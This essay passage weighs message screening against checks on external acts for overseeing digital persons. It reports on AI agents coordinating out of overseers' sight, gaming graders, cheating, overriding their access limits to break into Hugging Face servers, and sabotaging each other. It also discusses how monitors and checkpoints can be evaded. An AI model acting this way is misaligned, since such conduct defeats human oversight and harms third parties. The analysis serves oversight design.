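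Three people who all talk to each other would revolt, because each knows what the other two know. Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) applies the idea to public ceremonies and to advertisements during widely watched television events, where viewers also learn that everyone else is watching. For the same reason, a public noticeboard can help a conspiracy more than many private letters can.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein took the problem further in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). In one version of his game, Ines and her friend Tomas are thinking of cutting the server company's power. The plan can work only when an alarm is off. The alarm is more likely to be on than off, and only Ines can see which it is. If both act while the alarm is off, each gains 10. Anyone who acts alone, or while the alarm is on, loses 20. Anyone who stays at home neither gains nor loses. When the alarm is off,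 Ines's computer emails Tomas, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

If Tomas receives nothing, the alarm is probably on, so he stays at home. If Ines's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation, either the email got lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The first is slightly more likely, at about 50.25%, and in that case Tomas stays at home. Even if he would act in the other case, Ines can expect to lose about 5 by acting, so she stays at home.

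Tomas can follow this reasoning. If his computer has confirmed the first email and received no reply, his confirmation probably got lost. That would mean Ines is staying at home, so he stays at home too. The same argument applies after every later message, so the two may exchange fifty confirmations and still not act.

Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave like this. His result also depends on the endless confirmations. If the friends had agreed that Ines would send a single email and Tomas would not reply, she would be 99% sure he had received it, and could expect to gain 9.7 by acting. Conspirators can therefore cope with a slightly unreliable channel if they agree in advance how much assurance is enough, but they need an earlier, safer conversation to do so.

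Screening can stop that conversation. If Tomas doesn't answer, Ines can't tell whether he refused, got scared or never received the message. Each extra confirmation also gives the overseer another message to find, so the friends have reason to write less when they need more assurance. An overseer could therefore prevent some crimes without catching anybody, but would also discourage a lawful strike. The effect depends on people having something to lose by acting alone, because those who expect no penalty don't need to wait for each other.

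### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some were unintentionally given impossible tasks. Agents who got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave each other notes.

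The notes grew into a noticeboard, where 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

The agents pooled discoveries, recruited others and, during the attack, specialised in separate parts of the job. Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to get the answer to any of the tasks without solving it, and another later confirmed that this worked. An agent with a large computing budget took over much of the coordination. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they sampled had received work that traced back to it.

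The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give it up, but agreed when others urged it to sacrifice itself. These experiments are the best evidence that the group could do things its members couldn't do alone. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so a lone agent could not find out how the grading worked and then use that knowledge. With the noticeboard, an agent could use its last act to collect information for the others.

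Many agents treated the board as an authority. They announced plans, told each other to hold or go ahead, and gave each other time to object, although one allowed only about 40 seconds. After cases of mistaken identity, some began to sign their messages so that others could check who had sent them. These messages helped when one agent could spoil another's work. But the attack as a whole probably didn't depend on the assurance that Ines and Tomas need. The investigators found that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, which suggests that few saw much danger in acting alone.

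The mistake behind the attack also spread through the board. The agents had answers that would have passed, but they had read that the grader would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this check, which OpenAI did not use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents gained nothing on the test from the attack. Some of them might have made the same mistake alone, since its source was public. But new arrivals read it on the board as established fact, and hundreds of agents organised their work around it.

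It is difficult to estimate how much of the harm came from the messages. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. They concede that they would need further experiments to know how hard those results were to achieve, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents. By the end of the period they studied, the group had not found a general way to fool the grader it imagined.

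One persistent agent might have managed the break-in without a group. The agent that found working Hugging Face logins was also the first to read files from the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, another agent had already tried a leaked Hugging Face login in May, while looking for a file it needed for an unrelated task.

But that agent got its assignment through the messages, which then brought in the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, some only briefly. OpenAI found that agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The evidence that messages made the attack bigger is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made it possible.

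### How much warning the messages gave

An overseer who had been reading the noticeboard would have had some warning, though how much depends on what counts as the first sign of a plan. The table shows the time from each of several signs to about 04:40 on 11 July, when an agent first read files from Hugging Face's servers. All times are in UTC.

| Sign | When | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Security alert that staff traced to an earlier noticeboard | 27 June | About two weeks |
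| First message on the main noticeboard | 8 July, 23:00 | About 54 hours |
| Request for Hugging Face logins | 9 July, soon after 08:00 | Up to 45 hours |
| Working logins posted | 10 July, about 09:40 | About 19 hours |

Agents could run their own commands on the servers from about 16:00 on 11 July, some 65 hours after the first message.

The figure of 54 hours overstates the benefit of message screening. The first message was a request for help with an impossible task and had nothing to do with Hugging Face. It was suspicious only because these agents weren't supposed to talk to each other. In a town where people talk all day, it would look like an engineer asking her colleagues for advice. An overseer there would have had to wait for the request for logins, or perhaps for the logins themselves, which leaves between 19 and 45 hours. If the group had done everything ten times as fast, that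 would have left about 2 to 4.5 hours.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This fits the table, but it is weak evidence for what message screening would have achieved. The monitors read the reasoning that agents write out for themselves as they work, which for a digital person would be closer to reading thoughts than reading letters. OpenAI had also used the investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

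A long lead time is useless if nobody acts. After the security alert on 27 June, staff found that agents were using an improvised noticeboard and moving through OpenAI's network, but advised that the test need not stop. Another team had seen such activity in late May. The agents later overloaded the system that held the board, and it failed on 4 July. Staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the board, but the leaders who handled the incident did not understand what the messages meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board.

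OpenAI had some of the evidence two weeks early but lacked people who could both interpret it and stop the test. A society that paid for message screening would also have to provide such people, or the results would go unused.

### Limits of the evidence from July

OpenAI ran these tests without many of its usual safeguards, including its filters for dangerous hacking and the monitors that read agents' reasoning, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that the agents' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how often agents would behave like this under ordinary conditions.

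The group was also unusually uniform. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, and believes this training led the agents to cooperate without permission. Many readily accepted work from a stranger on the board, whereas Ines would presumably ask who the stranger was first.

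The board also did not attract a random sample of agents. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The high rate of joining therefore shows how frustrated agents with similar problems responded to each other, and agents who were not frustrated might have read the same messages and gone back to work.

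The investigators also worked under restrictions. They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company which questions to study. OpenAI set the period and could remove confidential information from what they published. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had lied. The counts of messages and participants are probably sound, because the investigators could trace nearly all the messages they sampled to their senders, but their account of why agents joined is less reliable.

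### A hundred mathematicians and a broken grader

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* gives a more hopeful picture of agents who can talk. Clark (2026) describes the study in detail in *Import AI 472*. DeepMind set 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions forbade cheating. They had a public noticeboard, private messages, and a shared library that published every proof the automatic grader accepted.

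After about an hour, the agents had genuinely solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found it could trick the grader into accepting false proofs. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine ignored the rule, and five gave in after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and the other 62 never noticed. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the pattern recurred when DeepMind repeated the experiment.

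The agents who gave in had seen others cheat without punishment, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff. They also had a reason to hurry, because the first agent to submit a proof removed the problem from the pool. They learned from the library both how to cheat and that cheating was safe. A private note could have explained the method, but their confidence that it was safe depended on seeing many false proofs accepted.

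The objectors used the same channels. One agent examined the library, worked out what had happened, wrote privately to three others and stopped proving theorems in protest. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, warned everyone on the noticeboard and left. Several proposed technical repairs. Agents also sent complaints through a channel they understood to lead to the organisers, but nobody read it during the run.

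The objectors outnumbered the cheats but could not stop them. They could not challenge a proof, remove a false one from the library or suspend anyone, and the people who could weren't listening. An organiser who had read the complaints would have had to act within minutes to save many of the problems, but he would not have needed to read any private messages, since the agents had addressed their complaints to him. Better complaint channels might therefore give an overseer some of the warning it hopes to get from screening, at least where some members of the group object.

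Communication increased both the cheating and the resistance to it. The Next Web reports the study's observation that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating, which is half right. The first agent found the flaw through its own work and might well have taken all 34 problems by itself. But the agents who copied the method from the library would have had to discover it independently, and the five who gave in to competitive pressure would have seen less of it. The cheats gained more from communication because a false proof took effect as soon as the grader accepted it, while a complaint had no effect until somebody with authority read it.

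Forbidding agents to communicate may not stop them. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although their task was supposed to let them only read the internet, not write to it. Clark reports that they asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out, and the company has since acknowledged the incident. Anderson mentions similar behavior in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between separate runs.

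The wiki was on the public internet, so posting there was an external act as well as a message. Overseers who watched only the outside network could in principle have found the posts. But the noticeboard in the July attack began inside OpenAI's own systems, where those overseers would not have seen the conversation.

### Groups whose members disagree

Nearly all the July agents came from the same model and wanted to pass the same test. Digital persons would have different employers, friends and consciences, and they might have more to lose. An agent whose run was about to end anyway lost little by sacrificing its chance of passing, whereas Ines would risk her marriage, her job and possibly her existence.

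People with different values would be more likely to refuse, and some might report what they had heard. The July agents give almost no evidence on how often this would happen. A few refused. One called the attack clearly unethical and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it accepted the veto. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. DeepMind's agents had a way to complain, and many used it. But they also ran on a different model and had explicit orders not to cheat, so the comparison can't show how much having a way to complain mattered.

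Persuasion makes refusals less reliable. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it now had authority. People sometimes give in to such pressure too. An uploaded human would have the same weakness, but she would also have friends to ask for advice and a lifetime of practice in distrusting strangers. No one has measured how far these would offset the weakness.

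Differences in values can make a joint plot unlikely, but they can also cause harm. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents with conflicting goals for the same software project tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

A mixed group would therefore have more knowledge to pool than a group of copies, but also more trouble agreeing how to use it and more members who might inform on the others. How these effects combine is unknown and probably varies with the crime. A group of copies with one aim is most like the July agents and should concern the overseer most. The diners in the virtual town, where somebody joked over lunch about cutting the company's power, were friends who disagree about most things, so the finding that nine out of ten agents joined an attack is a poor guide to what they would do.

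## What checks on external acts catch, and how late

An overseer who watches only external checkpoints has to stop a dangerous group without knowing what its members have said to each other, or even that they are a group. The overseer sees a request to move money, run a machine or make an object, and must decide from that request alone whether to allow it.

### How a checkpoint works

A checkpoint is useful only if the act has to pass through it. Digital persons are easier to confine than humans because they have no physical bodies. The virtual town where Ines lives could have only a handful of connections to the outside, with an inspector at each. But a single forgotten connection would let residents bypass every inspector. The attack on Hugging Face began inside one company's test and ended on another company's servers, so an overseer shouldn't be too confident that it has found every route.

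Inspectors also need to know who is placing an order. An order for a pump is unremarkable from a firm that makes cooling systems, but less so from a stranger whose account is a week old. If buyers have to identify themselves, the overseer can track what each has bought and knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

Software should check each request against a list of controlled goods or a spending limit, and most should pass at once. When the software finds a match, an inspector can ask what the goods are for. Large or irreversible acts should wait even if nothing looks wrong, since a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment but nobody can recall a released virus. The overseer would keep a record of every act it allowed, so that it could trace one it should have refused.

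The main strength of this design is that inspectors can judge what an act would do without understanding what the parties said to each other. Conspirators might write in code, invent a language, merge their minds, or be so alike that they didn't need to talk. If they planned a poisoning, they would still have to order the poison, and the order would look the same. The inspector only has to understand the goods, while someone screening messages has to follow a conversation between minds that may be cleverer than their own.

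An inspector can easily recognize the danger in a request for a well-known poison. The danger of an unfamiliar molecule is harder to recognize, and a payment alone gives an inspector very little information about its purpose. Banks and sellers of synthetic DNA both screen requests from humans in this way, and their results differ partly because their inspectors can learn different amounts from a request.

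### What banks report

American banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, each because somebody thought a transaction might involve a crime, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which don't require any suspicion. A financial institution must file one whenever a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a business day, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*.

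Investigators searched this material almost 64 million times in the year, but the reports seem to be better at filling in a case than at starting one. In 88.6% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened, the main subject appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7% began with a filing. Tax and money-laundering cases are also the most likely to leave traces at a bank. FinCEN links 15.1% of active investigations in the FBI's international terrorism programme to either kind of report, compared with 47.6% in the FBI's programme on organised drug crime.

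FinCEN doesn't give the share of suspicious-activity reports that prove useful, but its table of five FBI programmes allows a rough lower estimate. People under investigation in those programmes appeared in about 20,000 reports during the year, or 0.4% of the total. The true share must be higher, because other agencies also use the reports and some become useful years later. Even if it were ten times as high, about 96% of the reports would not have proved useful. About nine in ten of the users who answered a FinCEN survey said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime, although FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's value.

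The best figures on recovered money come from a FinCEN programme for victims of online fraud. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million stolen. FinCEN's partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million, about 26% of the total reported. This is close to a best case, since the victim has noticed the theft, reported it, and can say where the money went. Nobody can work out the equivalent share for all criminal money, because people who buy illegal drugs, for example, don't report what they paid.

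These results are poor partly because bank monitoring is late. Most payments go through before they are checked, and US rules generally give a bank 30 days after it detects something suspicious to file a report. A society of digital persons could hold payments until software had checked them. This would save some of the money that now disappears before anyone can freeze it, but it wouldn't reveal what a payment was for.

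### What sellers of DNA refuse

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers by sending the sequence as a text file. Jason Gammack, who works for one of these suppliers, describes the check in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls such companies "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". A supplier can refuse an order before making the DNA, whereas a bank's report usually doesn't prevent the reported act.

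Until recently, American suppliers did this voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy that pressures them through their customers. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

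It also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This rule is probably the closest existing model for an external checkpoint in a digital society, since the check is built into the machine and applies to every job. A digital person who controlled a workshop could face the same rule.

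The policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to close that gap, and bills are before both chambers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Senate's version would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to conduct screening, whoever their customers are.

Britain still relies on the government's voluntary guidance of October 2024, which covers both customers and sequences. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law. In the European Union, the European Commission has complained that national screening rules differ or don't exist. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes the Commission's proposed law, which would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop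 machines. It had not passed as of June 2026. American rules may affect suppliers abroad before these laws pass. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

Less is known about how well the screening works than about its rules. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030: more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of companies screen, 90% of those recognise a given dangerous order, and a criminal picks a company at random, the chance of catching him is 72%. The chance falls to zero if he knows which companies don't screen and picks one. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies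 and disclosures to leave criminals unsure which providers might let an order through. An overseer of digital persons would have the same reason to keep its weakest checkpoint secret, though secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how well the system worked.

Recognising a dangerous sequence is also getting harder. Most screening looks for resemblance to known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps its dangerous function. Ram reports that the previous American framework was due to move from screening for resemblance to screening for function in October 2026, but that the promised guidance was still missing less than two weeks before the deadline. The new policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them.

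This weakens the claim that inspectors need only understand the goods. If Ines were a far better engineer than any inspector, she might order something whose purpose no inspector could work out. The overseer could then refuse everything it didn't understand, which would be safe but would stop much of the useful work brilliant digital engineers might do. Or it could employ digital inspectors as capable as Ines, but then it would have to trust them.

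*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American policy, collects reactions from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, though some of its key terms are vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that biologists have other ways of altering DNA, and that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to exchange or buy back machines already in use, but doesn't require them to. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Her advice also applies to digital persons, because an overseer that expects some dangerous acts to get past its checkpoints has a reason to spend money on limiting the damage.

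### Twenty small payments

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay below it, so US law makes it a crime, called structuring, to split cash transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is honestly earned. Banks must also add up each customer's cash transactions for the day, even if they were made in different places or through different accounts. This works because the bank knows the accounts belong to the same person. When several people each bring part of the money, the bank has to know they are working together.

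Splitting a payment can greatly reduce the chance that a checkpoint flags it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ines and nineteen friends want to buy $200,000 of equipment for a weapon. If she pays in a single transfer, the checkpoint's software has a 95% chance of flagging it. If the twenty friends each pay $10,000 from separate accounts, the software treats each payment like any other small purchase and has a 1% chance of flagging it. The chance that all twenty pass is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%, so the chance that the software flags at least one is about 18%.

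The 18% figure probably overstates the chance of detection, because a reviewer who opens a flagged payment sees somebody spending $10,000 on a motor and may well approve it. The calculation also assumes that each payment has an independent chance of being flagged. If the software misses all the payments for the same reason, the chance of a flag could be as low as 1%.

If the overseer applied stricter rules and flagged 10% of small payments, it would have an 88% chance of flagging at least one of the twenty, but it would also flag ten times as many innocent people. Linking the accounts works better. If the overseer knows the twenty buyers are acting together, it can treat their payments as one purchase of $200,000, and the chance of a flag returns to 95%.

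| What the overseer checks | Chance of flagging the plot | Flags per million ordinary small payments |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer of $200,000 | 95% | Does not apply |
| Twenty payments, separately | 18% | 10,000 |
| Twenty payments, separately, under stricter rules | 88% | 100,000 |
| Twenty payments, as one purchase | 95% | 10,000, plus flags on innocent groups |

If the overseer recognised such groups only half the time, the chance of a flag would be about 57%, still three times as high as with no linking. So how well external-only monitoring catches split acts depends heavily on whether the overseer can find out who works with whom, and the design is meant to keep most of that information private.

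Copies are the easiest case. The overseer could require every digital person who opens a bank account to declare which mind she was copied from, and add up the payments of all copies from the same original, as a bank adds up one customer's deposits. Nobody would have to read what the copies wrote to each other. The rule would sometimes be unfair. For example, Ines might find her pump on hold because a copy she hadn't spoken to for years had bought a solvent. The rule would also do nothing about twenty friends who were not copied from the same mind.

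Sometimes the money or goods converge where an inspector can see them. If all twenty friends pay the same workshop, the checkpoint there can total the payments without knowing anything about the buyers. Banks already look for funnel accounts, which collect deposits from many places, and Orrick (2026) lists them among the patterns banks reported in cases of suspected human smuggling. The parts of a weapon usually have to be brought together somewhere, so an overseer could watch deliveries. But by the time the parts arrive at one address, the group may be close to finishing, and the overseer has lost most of its lead time.

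American law also lets banks share information with each other when they suspect money laundering or terrorism. Banks and other institutions mentioned such sharing in 48,223 suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*. The number rose by about 36% the following year, to more than 65,000, but that was still only 1.4% of reports. Investigators get much more from institutions when they already have a suspect. In 2025 they used another power to ask financial institutions about 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses, more than nine for each name. They could ask because they already had credible evidence from another source against those people and organisations.

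Sellers of DNA have the same reason to compare customers. Gammack warns that AI could help somebody divide a dangerous design into parts that look harmless when a supplier reviews them separately. Each supplier sees only its own orders, and a customer whom one refuses can try another. The new American policy helps with refused customers, because reports of flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, where an official could notice the same name twice. It helps less with unflagged orders. For those, GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat to its source, even when no single sequence would have raised concern. The signatories expect that knowing about the records will deter some criminals. It may, but investigators would normally consult the records after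 something had gone wrong. Comparing all customers' orders as they came in would be faster, but it would also let companies learn a good deal about their competitors' research.

Inspectors who see only external acts may be unable to tell how two people are connected. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports of suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025, nearly all from money-transfer and similar businesses. According to Orrick, 59% of the reports from these businesses gave as one reason for suspicion a relationship between sender and recipient that the business could not verify. Many of those people may have been relatives. In the virtual town, almost every friendship would be unverifiable, because people would form and conduct it out of the overseer's sight. Treating unexplained connections as suspicious would flag friends who shared the cost of a robot, while ignoring such connections could let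 conspirators pass as friends.

Residents could disclose whom they work with, for example by registering joint projects in exchange for quicker approval. Lawful businesses probably would, leaving inspectors fewer unexplained purchases to examine. Conspirators would stay unregistered or invent an innocent project. Records of who writes to whom would be harder to fake, but an overseer that collected them would no longer be monitoring only external acts. Strict external-only monitoring is therefore weak against unrelated people who split an act into small parts and never combine them where an inspector can see.

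### An hour that lasts six weeks

An overseer that reads no messages gets most of its lead time by delaying external acts. For a digital person running at a thousand times human speed, a one-hour hold lasts about 42 subjective days, but its effect depends on how long the act would take anyway. If Ines runs at that speed and orders a pump that takes two days to arrive, she already faces a subjective wait of five and a half years, and the hold adds about 2%. If she makes a payment that would normally clear in one second, the hold extends her subjective wait from 17 minutes to six weeks. Holds might therefore ruin digital persons who trade shares, while doing little harm to those who build bridges.

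An inspector who ran at Ines's speed could shorten the wait by doing a full subjective day's work on her request in 86 seconds. The overseer would have to pay for the hardware, and some checks would remain slow, because a faster inspector can't speed up a chemical test and a human supplier may be asleep. Procedures that depend on human offices would be intolerably slow for Ines. The 30 days that an American bank has to file a report would last 82 years for her.

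Holding an act also gives the people behind it time to react. During an hour's hold, plotters running at a thousand times human speed have six weeks to destroy evidence and prepare another route. If the overseer held only the acts it suspected, plotters would learn from any hold that they were under suspicion. Holding some harmless requests at random would make a hold less informative, but it would also delay innocent people. Holding only large acts causes less delay but gives people another reason to split them into smaller ones.

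The length of a hold should probably depend on how bad the act could be and whether anyone could undo it. A payment between two registered companies can go through at once if their banks can reverse it the next day. A rocket launch can wait a week, even though a week would feel like 19 years to the fastest customer, because few people launch rockets and the customer could slow herself down while she waited.

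### Acts that pass no checkpoint

Some dangerous acts need no new permission. A digital surgeon who operates through a robot already has permission to operate when she picks up the scalpel, and no inspector can delay each cut for an hour. A defender of external-only monitoring can answer that the robot should have its own limits, just as the new DNA machines must refuse unauthorised jobs. That works for new equipment, but society would also have to replace or modify old machines, which the American policy on DNA leaves to manufacturers' voluntary schemes.

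Persuasion is harder to catch. Suppose Ines writes to a human reservoir worker and convinces him to open a valve. She buys nothing, and he already has the key, so the checkpoint records at most that she sent a letter.

A defender of checking only external acts can reply that the reservoir can have its own safeguards, such as requiring two employees to open the valve, which work no matter who did the persuading. If he has to buy anything, the seller can check his order, as with the chemical that Ines's sister ordered. The defender can also point out that humans have always been able to talk each other into crimes, and that free societies accept some of that risk because they don't want officials to read everybody's letters.

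Ines's letter goes to a human, and an overseer could read letters to humans under either design. Message screening would therefore help only if she also discussed her plan with another digital person.

The comparison with human persuaders is weaker if Ines can write to a million people. If one in 100,000 agreed to help, she would have ten accomplices. The overseer could limit how many strangers she contacts. This would only require counting her letters, but newspapers and election candidates would need exceptions. A mass appeal would also be hard to keep secret. If 1% of those who refused told the police, there would be about 10,000 reports.

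Ines would do better to choose one employee and work on him patiently. If she is no more persuasive than a clever human, ordinary precautions at the reservoir are probably adequate. If she could talk almost anyone into almost anything, she could win over the second employee too, and eventually the inspectors.

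## What reading messages catches, and what it misses

An overseer who reads messages might learn of a plot before anyone orders a part, moves money or writes to a reservoir worker. But the overseer would first have to find the plot in an enormous amount of ordinary conversation.

### Ten thousand messages in a trillion

Suppose a billion digital persons each send 1,000 messages a day, and one message in 100 million belongs to a dangerous plot. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how often digital persons would plot. Of the trillion messages sent each day, 10,000 would be dangerous. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 9,900 true alarms a day and about a billion false ones, so only about one alarm in 100,000 would be true. On average, it would flag each digital person about once a day.

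Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because a classifier that caught every dangerous message would raise only 100 more true alarms. The false-alarm rate matters far more. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in a million, it would raise about a million false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 100 would be true.

A second check can achieve the same thing with less accurate software. Suppose a slower program with the same error rates rechecks every message the first one flagged. If the two programs' mistakes are unrelated, the second cuts the billion false alarms to a million and keeps 9,801 of the true alarms.

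Their mistakes would probably be related, though. The second program sees only messages that the first flagged as dangerous, such as the lunchtime joke about cutting the server company's power. If it also flags half of the harmless ones, 500 million false alarms remain. To do much better, it needs information that the first program lacked, such as the rest of the conversation or what the people at the table have bought lately. A good second stage therefore intrudes further on the privacy of the people it checks, nearly all of whom are innocent.

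Somebody must then review the remaining alarms. At five minutes each, a million alarms a day would take about 10,400 reviewers working eight-hour days, and a billion would take more than ten million. Faster digital reviewers would shorten the queue, but they would need more hardware, so the work would not get much cheaper.

Judging screening by the share of dangerous messages it catches makes it look worse than it is, because an overseer who finds one message from a plot can look for the others. If plotters sent 100 messages, a very strict classifier that flagged only 5% of dangerous messages would still have a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one. If that strictness cut its false-alarm rate to one in a billion, it would raise about 500 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, and a small office could check them all.

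| Screening method | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 0.1% false alarms | 9,900 | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| One classifier, one false alarm per million messages | 9,900 | 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Two classifiers with unrelated mistakes | 9,801 | 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| Two classifiers, the second fooled by half the false alarms | 9,801 | 500 million | 1 in 51,000 |
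| Strict classifier that recognises 5% of dangerous messages | 500 | 1,000 | 1 in 3 |

The last row assumes that the plotters are talkative and careless. If they send only five messages, the strict classifier's chance of flagging any of them falls to 23%. The row also assumes that each message has an independent chance of giving them away, but people who are careful in one message are usually careful in the next. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites studies in which language models exchanged secrets in ordinary-looking text without an overseer detecting them. So screening would probably catch many plots by ordinary people and miss a larger share of those by the most capable minds, who could do the most damage.

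### Traders in a recorded chat room

Financial firms have long had to keep their employees' messages. According to the US Department of Justice, currency traders at rival banks used a private chat room from December 2007 to January 2013 to coordinate their dealings in dollars and euros. They called themselves "The Cartel" and sometimes wrote in code. In 2015, four banks agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal fines. In 2019, the European Commission fined five banks €1.07 billion over currency traders' chats.

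The chats were excellent evidence once investigators had them, but the banks had held them in their records for years without anybody stopping the traders. The European Commission learned of the cartels because another bank, UBS, confessed in return for immunity. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar confession in the truck industry, where the manufacturer MAN revealed a cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Recording messages therefore does little to prevent wrongdoing unless somebody reads them and wants to act on them. A bank that profits from its traders has little reason to read their messages, while a public overseer would have more.

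People who read the same messages can disagree about what they prove. Prosecutors in New York charged three members of the chat room and showed a jury their conversations, but the jury acquitted all three in 2018.

Many other employees of financial firms used channels that their employers did not record. Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* explains that American brokers must keep business messages for at least three years. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began to apply such rules to texts and apps like WhatsApp. Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* counts about 60 firms that the SEC charged from 2021, with penalties totaling about $2.7 billion, an average of about $45 million per firm.

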